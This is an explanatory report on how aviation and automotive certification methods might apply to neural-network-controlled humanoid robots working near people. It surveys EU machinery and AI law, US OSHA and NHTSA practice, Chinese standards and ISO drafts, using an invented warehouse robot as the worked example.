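# Certifying robots that work among people: what aviation and automotive safety rules can supply

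## What certification is, and how aircraft and cars get it

Certification is a formal finding by an authorized body that a product meets stated safety requirements. An airliner needs one before it can carry passengers. In Europe, Japan and much of the rest of the world, a car needs one before it can be sold; in the United States, the manufacturer instead declares that the car complies, under legal penalty. Industrial robots have had safety rules for decades, but those rules relied heavily on fences, which protect people whatever the robot does. Companies now want to remove the fences and let robots controlled by neural networks walk among workers. Aviation and road transport have long experience of approving dangerous machines that share space with the public, and the question is how much of their method would work for these robots.

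The car industry uses two methods of certification. In type approval, an authority approves a design before sale, and the approval covers every unit built to that design. In self-certification, the maker legally declares that its product meets the rules, and the authority checks this only afterwards. Self-certification counts as certification in the sense above only because the law entitles the maker to decide that the product complies.

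Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly or failing safely. For example, a laser scanner might cut the power to a robot arm when somebody steps too close. An engineer can estimate how often the scanner will fail and arrange for the arm to stop when it does. This approach is harder to apply to a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on data to turn sensor readings and instructions into robot movements. Such a network can injure someone while every component works as intended, for instance by mistaking a gloved hand for a parcel and closing the gripper. An analysis of component failures would not find this hazard.

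### The example robot, and a real one

The numbers from here on are for an invented warehouse robot. It has two legs, weighs 130 kg, stands 1.8 m tall and walks at up to 1 m/s, with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor. A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls it. A VLA is a learned policy, built on a large pre-trained model, that takes camera images and instructions in words ("put the blue totes on the trolley") and outputs movements. The robot is dynamically stable, meaning that it stays upright only while powered and actively balancing, so it falls over when switched off. Its owner runs 500 of these robots for 4,000 hours a year each, roughly two shifts every working day, for a total of 2 million robot-hours a year.

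Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, announced a very similar machine on 15 September 2026. Its Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, stands 1.81 m tall and can repeatedly lift 22.7 kg, techAU reports. Earlier Digits had to work behind physical barriers. Agility built the new one to work near people without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Sensors and AI software detect people, and a separate safety controller makes the robot stop or sit down if somebody comes too close. It may need to sit because a legged robot cannot simply cut its own power. The motive for removing the barriers is commercial, as Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each one needs its own plexiglass walls.

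Agility expects to offer early access in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year, with the European Union and the United Kingdom as its first markets outside North America. The company has little operating experience by the standards of transport. It has logged more than 65,000 hours at nine customers' sites, with models that worked behind barriers, and the example fleet would log as many in twelve days. Claims Journal adds that legged humanoids are less predictable than similar wheeled machines and pose a bigger risk near people. "Cooperatively safe" is Agility's own description, and techAU points out that Digit 5 has not yet shipped or been certified.

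Other makers are not far behind. The research firm Omdia estimated worldwide shipments of humanoid robots in 2025 at about 13,000, most from Chinese companies. But many went to laboratories and shows, where they do no regular work beside people.

### Approving an airliner

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies them in the European Union. The two agencies follow very similar procedures. The first step is to settle the certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. For a large airliner, the list starts from the airworthiness code for transport aircraft, Part 25 of the American regulations, which covers matters ranging from wing strength to aisle width. The maker works to the version in force on the day it applies, so designers have a fixed target, but the application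 lapses after five years, which stops them from relying on old rules indefinitely.

When an aircraft design has a novel or unusual feature that existing standards do not cover, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design that must give an equivalent level of safety. Boeing's 787, for example, carried large lithium-ion batteries that the standards did not adequately address, so in 2007 the FAA issued special conditions that required, among other things, protection against runaway heating. Boeing estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days of each other, and the FAA grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the installation. Special conditions gave the FAA a way to regulate a new technology, but not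 knowledge of how it fails. Anyone writing special conditions for a learned policy would face much the same problem.

When an aircraft fits no category, the FAA can assemble a certification basis from parts of several codes and add its own criteria. It did this in 2024 for Joby Aviation's electric air taxi, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. The agency can also accept a design that does not meet a rule exactly if other features provide an equivalent level of safety. A humanoid robot would need both kinds of flexibility.

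Once the certification basis is agreed, the maker and the authority settle the means of compliance, which is the kind of evidence that will count for each requirement. EASA sorts these into ten kinds, among them calculation, safety assessment, laboratory test, flight test and simulation. Some requirements almost define their own test. The structure must carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without failing, so makers bend a full-size wing. An airliner with more than 44 seats must let everybody out within 90 seconds through no more than half its exits, and makers have shown this by evacuating cabins full of volunteers in the dark. Flight software has no test as conclusive as these. The accepted evidence is largely about how engineers specified, wrote and checked the code, which makes this approach hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody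 wrote its behaviour.

Demonstrating compliance takes up most of the years spent on certification. The maker runs the tests and analyses, files a report against each requirement and signs a statement that the design complies. The authority's engineers choose which items to examine themselves, and its pilots fly the aircraft. The FAA delegates much of the remaining checking to the maker's own staff, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Towards the end, the aircraft makes ordinary flights for at least 150 hours, or 300 if the engines are of a new type, to see whether everything works reliably.

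The authority then issues a type certificate, which covers the design and the limits within which crews may fly it. Before issuing one, the FAA must find that the design meets every applicable requirement and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. Because the certificate is for a design, the maker needs a separate production approval, for which it must show that its quality system will produce aircraft that match the drawings. Each finished aircraft also gets its own airworthiness certificate.

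Before an airline can sell tickets on a certified aircraft, it needs its own certificate, and in the United States the first airline to bring a new type into service must fly 100 hours of proving flights. Pilots of large aircraft need a type rating, which requires training and a flight check on that type. Licensed mechanics maintain the aircraft to a programme based on the maker's instructions, and the authority can order changes across the fleet through airworthiness directives. Type certification assumes that all these people are in place. A designer may rely on a trained pilot to notice a warning and respond correctly within seconds, and much of the safety of air travel depends on such people rather than on the hardware.

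### Approving a car

The United States does not approve cars before they are sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet them. NHTSA investigates when a certified vehicle appears to fall short. The standards suit self-certification because they consist largely of tests that anyone with the equipment can repeat. One test requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. NHTSA buys cars on the open market and repeats some of the tests, and a failure can lead to a recall.

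Most other large car markets require an authority to approve a car's design before it is sold. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries write common regulations on features such as brakes, lamps and steering, and recognise each other's approvals under them. The maker submits documents and sample vehicles to one country's approval authority, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority. A technical service, usually a testing company designated by the authority, carries out the tests. The authority also checks how the factory will keep production to the approved design before granting approval. In the EU, Regulation 2018/858 combines the separate approvals into one for the whole vehicle, and the maker issues a certificate of conformity with every car it builds to that type. An American self-certificate has no standing in this system. According to Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály,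 Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*, it would not help a car on Czech roads.

European law also allows an authority to approve a vehicle whose new technology is incompatible with an existing rule, if the maker shows at least equivalent safety. The approval is valid across the EU only once the European Commission has authorised it.

### Fitting in a car with no driver

Both systems developed around a human at the controls, and this leaves a gap in American law. A fully automated car needs no approval from NHTSA as long as it keeps its steering wheel, brake pedal and mirrors, according to Infobae's *Robotaxi de Tesla bajo la lupa* (2026). The standards cover the car's equipment but not how well it drives. NHTSA made this distinction when it proposed new brake rules in June 2026. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, reports that the agency regards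 whether a vehicle brakes appropriately in a given situation as a separate question about the automated driving system.

A car without manual controls, however, immediately conflicts with the standards. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, after Tesla had certified that it met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. NHTSA's file, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. One issue is the extent to which Tesla simply decided that certain standards did not apply.

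The brake is the hardest to explain. FMVSS 135 says "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control", but the Cybercab has no foot control, according to *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026), a report by the trade site Primary Ignition. NHTSA also wants to know whether Tesla certified cars with a temporary wheel and pedals and removed them before delivery. It sent Tesla 21 requests to answer under oath. Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked the agency to treat the whole reply as confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version. By early November NHTSA had not found that the car breaks any standard, and it may yet accept Tesla's reasoning. But self-certification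 permits a company to sell rides before the regulator has seen the grounds for the certificate, and passengers were already paying for them.

Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary whose robotaxi also lacks manual controls, asked for an exemption instead. NHTSA may grant a temporary exemption if it finds that doing so serves the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as a compliant one. Zoox applied in the late summer of 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, and the agency agreed in July 2026. The exemption caps Zoox at 2,500 vehicles a year, and the company had to remove or cover any statement that its cars fully comply, Centrum.cz reports. An aviation authority would probably have handled a missing pedal through an equivalent-safety finding, as part of the ordinary approval and with no cap on numbers. A robot maker would benefit from checking early which of these two situations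 applies to its product.

NHTSA is rewriting its standards that assume a human driver. By September 2026 it had begun eight rulemakings, on subjects including brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and mirrors. The existing standards stay in force until it finishes. The brake proposal would remove the pedal requirement for vehicles driven only by an automated system but keep the stopping-distance requirements. On 23 October NHTSA published a proposal on lamps, with comments due by 25 November, and it scheduled a workshop on exemptions and automated-driving rules for 1 and 2 December, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

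All of that removes obstacles, but rules on the driving itself are further off. In July the administration was working on requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). NHTSA plans to start by asking the public how to measure driving competence with objective and repeatable tests. It tentatively scheduled that first notice, which comes before a proposed rule, for October 2026.

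An earlier attempt, AV STEP, was a proposed voluntary federal programme for automated vehicles, which NHTSA withdrew on 26 June 2026. Covington reports that industry comments suggested hardly anyone would take part, while safety advocates objected that a voluntary scheme could not be comprehensive enough. A voluntary scheme for humanoids would probably draw the same two objections. The SELF DRIVE Act, pending in Congress, would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations specific to automated vehicles.

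On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes vehicle rules, adopted a regulation on automated driving systems in general. Its earlier Regulation 157 covered only automated lane-keeping. A maker who wants approval under the new regulation must run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks over the product's whole life, and submit it to audit. The maker must also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and trials on real roads, and the simulation tools must meet their own credibility criteria (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). After approval the maker must keep monitoring and reporting how the vehicles perform, and each vehicle carries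 a recorder for safety data.

A fully autonomous vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) also mentions that the forum amended around ninety older UN regulations in one sitting so that they fit vehicles without driver controls. NHTSA is adapting its standards one at a time.

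Draft Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the United Nations' formal notice of 30 July 2026, the parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027. UN News and Connected Automated Driving had both expected it to take effect within about a month. The United States is not a party to the agreement. Its delegation voted for a parallel global technical regulation, but according to Covington, that text will have no legal force in America until NHTSA completes its own rulemaking.

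The UN regulation is the most useful of these models for robots, because the authority judges an argument about behaviour rather than checking for particular parts. However, no authority has yet granted an approval under the 2026 text, and the terms "unreasonable risk" and "competent driver" leave a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case.

### The regimes side by side, and what does not transfer

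| Regime | Checks before sale or service | Who makes them | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, US and EU | Design against the certification basis, with any special conditions; factory quality system; each aircraft; then the airline, its pilots and its maintenance | Aviation authority, with much of the work delegated to the maker's staff | Defect reports, airworthiness directives, continuing inspection of airlines |
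| Car, US | The maker's own tests and analysis against the federal standards | The maker | NHTSA tests some cars, investigates, and can seek recalls and fines |
| Car without manual controls, US exemption | Public interest, and safety at least equal to that of a compliant car | NHTSA | Time limit and a cap of 2,500 vehicles a year |
| Car, UN and EU type approval | Design against each regulation; arrangements for keeping production to it | Approval authority, with a technical service for the tests | Checks on production, market surveillance, recalls |
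| Automated driving system, UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Audit of the safety management system; safety case; simulation, track and road tests | Approval authority | Continuous monitoring and reporting; recorded safety data |

Aviation authorities can spend years examining each new aircraft type because new types are rare. Boeing's latest wholly new airliner, the 787, received its type certificate in 2011, and the Airbus A350 followed in 2014. Humanoid robots change much faster. Agility has already replaced Digit 4 with a heavier machine on redesigned legs, and several competitors are making similar changes. The maker of a VLA can also change the behaviour of a whole fleet by retraining the model and sending out an update. If certifying each version took five years, manufacturers would have stopped selling it by the time it was approved.

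Aviation rules also allow only trained and licensed people to fly aircraft. The pickers and cleaners around the example robot hold no licence for it, and a visiting lorry driver may never have seen one before. Roads are somewhere in between, since drivers have to pass a test but pedestrians do not. A certificate for the robot could perhaps assume that a trained supervisor is somewhere on the site, but it could hardly assume that anyone within reach of the robot's arms will react correctly.

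The breadth of the robot's job also makes it harder to certify. A brake does one thing, and its stopping distance captures most of what matters about it. Automated driving is far more complicated but is still one task. The example robot takes instructions in ordinary language, so nobody can list in advance everything it will be asked to do. Its maker can narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain, the stated conditions of place, people, task and environment in which a system is meant to work. Car makers do this too, with limits on roads, weather and speed. But it is much harder to set limits on what a warehouse worker might say to a robot that appears to understand English than to restrict a car to one city.

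Finally, roads have shared rules. Lanes, signals and rights of way let people predict roughly what others will do. The UN's competent driver is a usable benchmark only because there is a traffic code for drivers to obey and a long record of crashes to compare with. No statute settles whether a person or a robot gives way at the end of a warehouse rack. There is also no comparable record of how often competent warehouse workers fall onto colleagues, so "as safe as a human" would need a good deal of work before it could serve as a standard indoors.

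The maker could not apply under the UN regulation either. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles, according to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs. The tracker also reports that UN expert groups have concluded that even delivery robots, which travel on pavements and streets, may need their own category in future. The law treats a robot that walks around inside a warehouse as a machine.

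## Finding which rules apply to a robot

The maker of a robot has to find the applicable rules alone, because no authority agrees a certification basis with the maker. The rules include laws, which set out what the product must achieve and who checks it, and technical standards, which describe how to achieve it. Committees of engineers write the standards, and following them is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. The maker can narrow the search by asking five questions in order.

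1. Where will the maker sell the robot? The European Union regulates the product before sale, the United States mostly regulates the employer who uses it, and China is still writing its mandatory rules.
2. Will it work in a workplace closed to the public, or in a home or shop? Most robot standards apply on only one side of that line.
3. Does it stay in one place? A bolted-down arm needs only the industrial-robot standard, but a robot that travels creates hazards which that standard does not cover.
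4. Does it stay upright when the power goes off? If it does not, no published standard covers its walking.
5. Does a machine-learning component perform a safety function, meaning one that protects people and whose failure could increase the risk to them? In the EU, the answer can decide whether the maker may assess the robot itself.

The example robot walks, falls over without power and works in a warehouse closed to the public. Suppose its maker wants to sell it in Europe and America. These facts leave the fifth question open, because its answer depends on how the maker designs the part that keeps the robot away from people.

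### The European Machinery Regulation

The main European law for robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers assemblies of linked parts, with a drive system and at least one moving part, joined together for a specific application. It excludes cars, aircraft, military machines and machines specially designed for temporary research use in laboratories. A robot designed for warehouses is still covered if a university buys it.

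The term "specific application" does not fit a humanoid well. A machine that cannot perform a specific application by itself counts as partly completed machinery. It gets no CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU law, and whoever builds it into a finished system takes on the full duties of a manufacturer. Suppliers of bare robot arms have long sold them on this basis. But a machine that lacks only the software for its intended task legally counts as complete, so the maker of the example robot could not leave the safety assessment to the warehouse by delivering the VLA later.

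The maker must carry out a risk assessment, design the robot to meet the essential health and safety requirements in the Regulation's Annex III, and compile a technical file. It must then complete a conformity assessment, the European procedure for showing that a product meets the law. Annex I, a list of machines that need special care, determines how much outside scrutiny this involves.

If Annex I does not mention a machine, the maker checks its own design, signs a declaration of conformity and fixes the CE mark. This is close to the American self-certification of cars, except that the European requirements are mostly general aims rather than repeatable tests. Part B of Annex I covers dangerous machines such as circular saws and presses. Makers may also assess these themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. For anything in Part A, the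 maker has to use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by an EU state. The body can examine the design once, approve the maker's whole quality system or verify each unit separately, which would be slow for 500 robots. Its identification number follows the CE mark, so if there is no number, the buyer knows that the maker did its own assessment.

Humanoid robots do not appear in Annex I, so a company that builds a 130 kg walking robot may declare its conformity without a notified body, even though no complete harmonised standard exists for it. Even a hand-fed circular saw needs a notified body if its manufacturer does not follow the harmonised standards. The European Commission can add categories to Part A on grounds that include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both grounds seem to fit humanoids well. However, the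 Commission must first find a serious inherent risk, drawing on accident data among other things, and there is little such data because these robots have hardly begun to work outside barriers.

A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has adopted at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that conforms to the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An inspector who disagrees has to show what is wrong. Without such a standard, the maker has to justify each design decision directly against the law. If the standards bodies refuse a request or miss the deadline, the Commission can write common specifications itself, and products that conform to them get the same presumption.

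The supporting documents for the new Regulation are late. In April 2026 the first decision to cite harmonised standards under it was still to come, according to draft expert-group minutes from the European Commission (2026). The Commission's official guide was due in the last quarter of the year, and IBF Solutions (2026), a machinery-safety consultancy, had seen only draft chapters dated 18 October. Makers must still carry out the risk assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing it on current technical standards in the meantime, and taking account of the state of science and technology to limit liability.

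### When a safety function uses machine learning

Part A has only six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, and two of them cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One is for components that a supplier sells separately, and the other is for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the outside assessment covers only that system, and the maker still assesses the rest of the robot.

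Suppose the example robot has a laser scanner and a conventional safety controller that stop it when somebody comes close. No learned component performs a safety function, so the maker may assess the whole robot itself. This holds even if the VLA is as hard to understand as any other large neural network, because its job is to move totes. If the maker replaces the scanner with a neural network that recognises people in camera images, that network performs a safety function, and the maker may no longer assess the whole robot itself. Agility may face this question in Europe, since Digit 5 relies partly on AI software to detect people.

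Balance is easier to overlook as a safety function. Many developers train walking controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error in simulation. If the risk assessment relies on such a network to sit the robot down safely in an emergency, the network is arguably performing a safety function too, even if its engineers think of it only as a walking controller.

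The harder problem is the word "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether it covers only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also the much more common systems that a maker trains beforehand and then freezes. The ordinary meaning favours the narrow reading, because a frozen network does not evolve. Annex III also supports that reading, because it requires the maker to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life. But the reasons for wanting an outside assessor apply equally to a frozen network, which is just as hard to inspect and will misread images that nobody can list in advance. The narrow reading would also leave almost nothing in the two categories.

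Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious maker can either submit a learned detector to a notified body or keep learned components out of the safety functions. The second option is cheaper, and more makers will probably choose it.

### What the Omnibus did to the AI Act

Robot makers had expected to comply with both machinery law and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU changed this with an amending regulation, the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

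The Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and robust. The Omnibus delayed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change was recent enough that ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026), published in June, still described the Act as fully applicable from August 2026.

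For machines, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties and also moved machinery law into a different part of the Act, where those duties no longer bind the maker directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* fairly describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, but a maker designing a robot for sale in 2027 has no finished text to design to. In the meantime, a high-risk system that follows harmonised standards written for the AI Act also has the presumption of conformity under machinery law.

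AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product also needs an outside conformity assessment. The Omnibus excludes software that serves only convenience or performance from the definition of a safety component, but keeps any software whose failure would endanger health and safety. The example robot's VLA surely fits that description, because it can walk a heavy machine into somebody. Its classification therefore depends on whether the robot needs an outside assessment. If conventional devices perform all the safety functions, the robot doesn't need one, and on a plain reading the VLA is not high-risk. The new requirements would then not apply to the VLA, even though it controls where the robot puts its hands.

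If a learned detector does require assessment by a notified body, it is less clear whether the VLA also becomes high-risk, because the assessment covers only the detector. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give a general method rather than a complete list, and they predate the Omnibus's change to the definition of a safety component.

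The robot's owner could also bring it under the Act by how it uses the cameras. The Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as a sensitive use, so a warehouse that used the robot's video to score its pickers would have a high-risk system from December 2027, regardless of how safely the robot walked.

### The United States

No American agency approves a warehouse robot's safety before sale. The law mainly places duties on the employer. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires every employer to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on this clause where it has no specific standard, and it has none for robots. To prove a violation, OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry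 recognised it, that it was likely to cause serious harm and that a feasible remedy existed.

Voluntary standards help OSHA enforce the general duty clause, because an employer can hardly claim that a hazard was unknown when its industry has documented it and a way to control it. The clause is weaker against new hazards. If a humanoid robot falls on a warehouse picker, OSHA could point to the maker's manual as evidence that the danger was known, but it would have no published standard for walking robots to show what the employer should have done. In 2025 the maximum penalty for one serious violation was about $16,500, much less than the likely price of the robot, so liability claims and insurance may influence employers more than the penalty does.

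Some general OSHA rules apply too. One requires guards on dangerous moving parts. Another, known as lockout/tagout, requires workers to isolate a machine from its energy sources before servicing it and to make any stored energy safe. The example robot stores energy when it stands, because it could fall if a technician isolated the battery. The owner therefore needs a hoist or a stand to support it.

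OSHA also requires most electrical equipment in workplaces to be approved by a nationally recognised testing laboratory. These laboratories are private companies, such as UL Solutions and Intertek, that OSHA has accepted as competent to test products against particular standards. They can also evaluate equipment on site, as one has done for Digit. A laboratory's mark is the closest thing to a certificate that American robots normally have. For robots, the mark has mostly covered electric shock, fire and the basic machinery, so a buyer cannot use it to predict how a VLA will behave around an unexpected object, such as a coat on the floor.

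The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates robots for the home. It does not approve products before sale, and it has no mandatory standard for household humanoids, but it can seek a recall of a product with a dangerous defect. By law, the Commission must rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the risk and most makers are likely to follow it. Industry committees therefore get the first chance to set the rules for home robots.

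The main committees belong to the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), the American robot industry's trade body, and to ASTM International, whose robotics committee is developing test methods for robots in public areas and for humanoids. Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, has urged American policymakers to prefer voluntary standards to binding regulation. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which carries her recommendations, notes that Agility has a commercial interest in the outcome. But the company also has engineers who know how its robots fall, and few regulators employ anyone with that knowledge.

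### China

China made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to the Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), so its rules will affect a large share of the world's humanoids. News reports have described several Chinese documents as regulation, but only some of them will be binding.

The first is a plan for the whole field. The technical committee for humanoid robots at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) presented a national system of standards in Beijing. Ta Nea's *Η Κίνα προηγείται στην κούρσα των ρομπότ και έφτιαξε ρυθμιστικό πλαίσιο* (2026) dates the presentation to 28 February 2026. More than 120 research institutes, companies and users worked on the system. 24 Chasa lists its six parts: common foundations, computing, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. The system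 shows which standards China intends to have, so a maker cannot comply with it as it would with a standard.

In autumn 2026 China's State Administration for Market Regulation approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. The perception standard is numbered GB/T 48317.2. The T means that it is recommended, since mandatory standards have the prefix GB alone. A recommended standard binds a maker only if a law or contract refers to it. The perception standard covers function and performance, and one of its aims is to make products easier to compare. It would help a buyer choose between two robots, but meeting it would not show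 that either is safe.

The mandatory standards are further off. In early December 2026 MIIT published a plan for nine of them, each with 18 months for drafting, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026). 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that the public could comment from 3 to 9 December. Most coverage has focused on the ethics standard, which would require robots to identify themselves as robots, let users switch off an emotional mode with one touch, and bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence. For a warehouse, the standards on electrical and mechanical safety, chargers and data recording matter more. These accounts draw largely on the state news agency Xinhua, and they describe proposals to write standards, not finished drafts. If work starts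 at once and stays on schedule, the texts will be ready around the middle of 2028.

China's export rules are a more immediate concern for a company that buys Chinese robots for use elsewhere. From 29 December 2026, exporters need a licence to ship certain legged robots out of the country, the Global Times adds.

### The technical standards

Most of the standards that a maker would consult come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and national bodies then adopt them.

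| Standard | Scope | Status in late 2026 | Use for the example robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2:2025 | Industrial robots, and their integration into working systems | Published; American version is ANSI/A3 R15.06 | Arms and grippers, but not walking |
| ISO 3691-4:2023 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published | Ideas on travel and on detecting people; assumes a truck, not a biped |
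| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots (2014 edition); service robots (revision) | Revision at final approval in September | None in the warehouse; relevant at home |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | Committee draft; publication aimed at May 2028 | The closest fit |
| ANSI/A3 R15.108 | American project on legged and other balancing robots | In development | Likely fit in the United States |

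ISO 10218 is the best established. The 2025 revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It makes the functional safety requirements explicit, adds cybersecurity, and incorporates the rules for robots that work close to people, including contact limits that were previously in a separate document. When a reader asked in the article's comments whether a humanoid could count as an industrial robot, another reader, Akshay Chalana, replied that the old edition excluded robots on mobile platforms entirely, while the new one excludes only the hazards of their mobility. On that reading, the standard covers the example robot's arms but not its legs.

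ISO 25785-1 covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include bipeds, four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, told ZDNet Korea (2026) that the industry had found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, so the committee based the scope on what happens when a robot loses power. That seems a good choice, since a robot with a face and a wheeled base may be no more likely to fall than a trolley.

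The draft applies only in industrial environments, which it defines as workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited. It would cover the example robot in a distribution centre but probably not the same robot stocking shelves in an open supermarket. The draft does not address the hazards of freezer work, so a cold store would need extra analysis. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, so a maker whose staff take over remotely when the VLA gets stuck would have to consider that mode separately. A second part, on fitting such robots into a particular workplace, will come later.

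### Selling a walking robot before its standard exists

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027, about sixteen months before the target date for ISO 25785-1. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard, on a three-year timetable that Franklin calls fast. Once it is published, following it will give manufacturers a presumption of conformity in Europe only after a European standards committee adopts the text and the Commission assesses it and publishes the reference. The adoption work began on 9 January 2026, according to *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Digit 5 is due on the European market before the process is complete, so Agility will probably have to launch it without that presumption.

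Meanwhile the maker has to apply Annex III directly, and some of its requirements seem written for machines that stand still when switched off. Machinery must be stable enough to avoid overturning or falling. A power interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation. After a normal stop, the energy supply to the motors must be cut, a requirement the example robot cannot meet while standing up.

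The Regulation has some room for such a machine. If there are operational reasons to keep the motors powered, the maker may use an operational stop, provided that the control system monitors and maintains the stopped condition. An emergency stop may trigger "safeguard movements" where necessary, which could include a controlled sit. Under the general principles, a maker who cannot meet an objective with the current state of the art must come as close to it as possible. A maker could build a reasonable argument from these provisions, perhaps citing a reserve battery large enough for the robot to sit down after the main one fails, and a limit on how close the robot may walk to people. But competent engineers could disagree about whether these measures come close enough to the objectives, and the purpose of a standard is to settle such disagreements once for the whole industry.

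A maker can still use existing standards. A harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity for the parts of the law it covers, so a harmonised version of ISO 10218 could in principle help show that the robot's arms comply. For walking, the maker could follow the committee draft and record any departures from it, though the text may change before 2028. The maker could also pay a test house for an opinion. If the robot is outside Annex I, that opinion has no special legal standing, because the Regulation prescribes self-assessment for such machines. It may still persuade customers, who have less reason than usual to trust the maker's signed declaration.

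### The same robot in a home

Suppose the maker now offers the robot to households, to fold laundry and clear the table. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation may then no longer apply. It excludes household appliances for domestic use where the EU's electrical or radio equipment laws cover them, and it does not define "household appliance". The Commission's guide to the old directive listed washing, cleaning and cooking as typical functions, and these are much of what people want a home robot to do. If the robot is excluded and has Wi-Fi, it would come under the Radio Equipment Directive, which has its own safety requirements and generally lets the maker assess compliance itself. The Part A rule on learned safety functions would not apply. A robot used around children could therefore face less outside scrutiny than one that works among trained adults, which legislators probably did not intend.

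If the authorities treat the home robot as machinery, the same assessment routes apply as for the warehouse robot. The maker must also give the buyer the essential safety information on paper, because the users are not professionals.

A home robot needs a completely different set of standards, because ISO 10218 and ISO 25785-1 cover only industrial workplaces. A note from ISO refers makers of home robots to ISO 13482. Le Fil Robotique reports that the new edition of that standard was at the final approval stage in September 2026 but not yet published. In the United States, OSHA does not regulate a family that employs a cleaner, although an agency that sends carers into homes must still provide them with a safe workplace. Otherwise the Consumer Product Safety Commission is responsible for the robot, and it will usually learn of a problem only after the robot is in use. China's proposed ethics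 standard has little bearing on a robot that carries totes, but it would apply in full to a home version that chats with its owner.

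## Describing where the robot will work and what could go wrong

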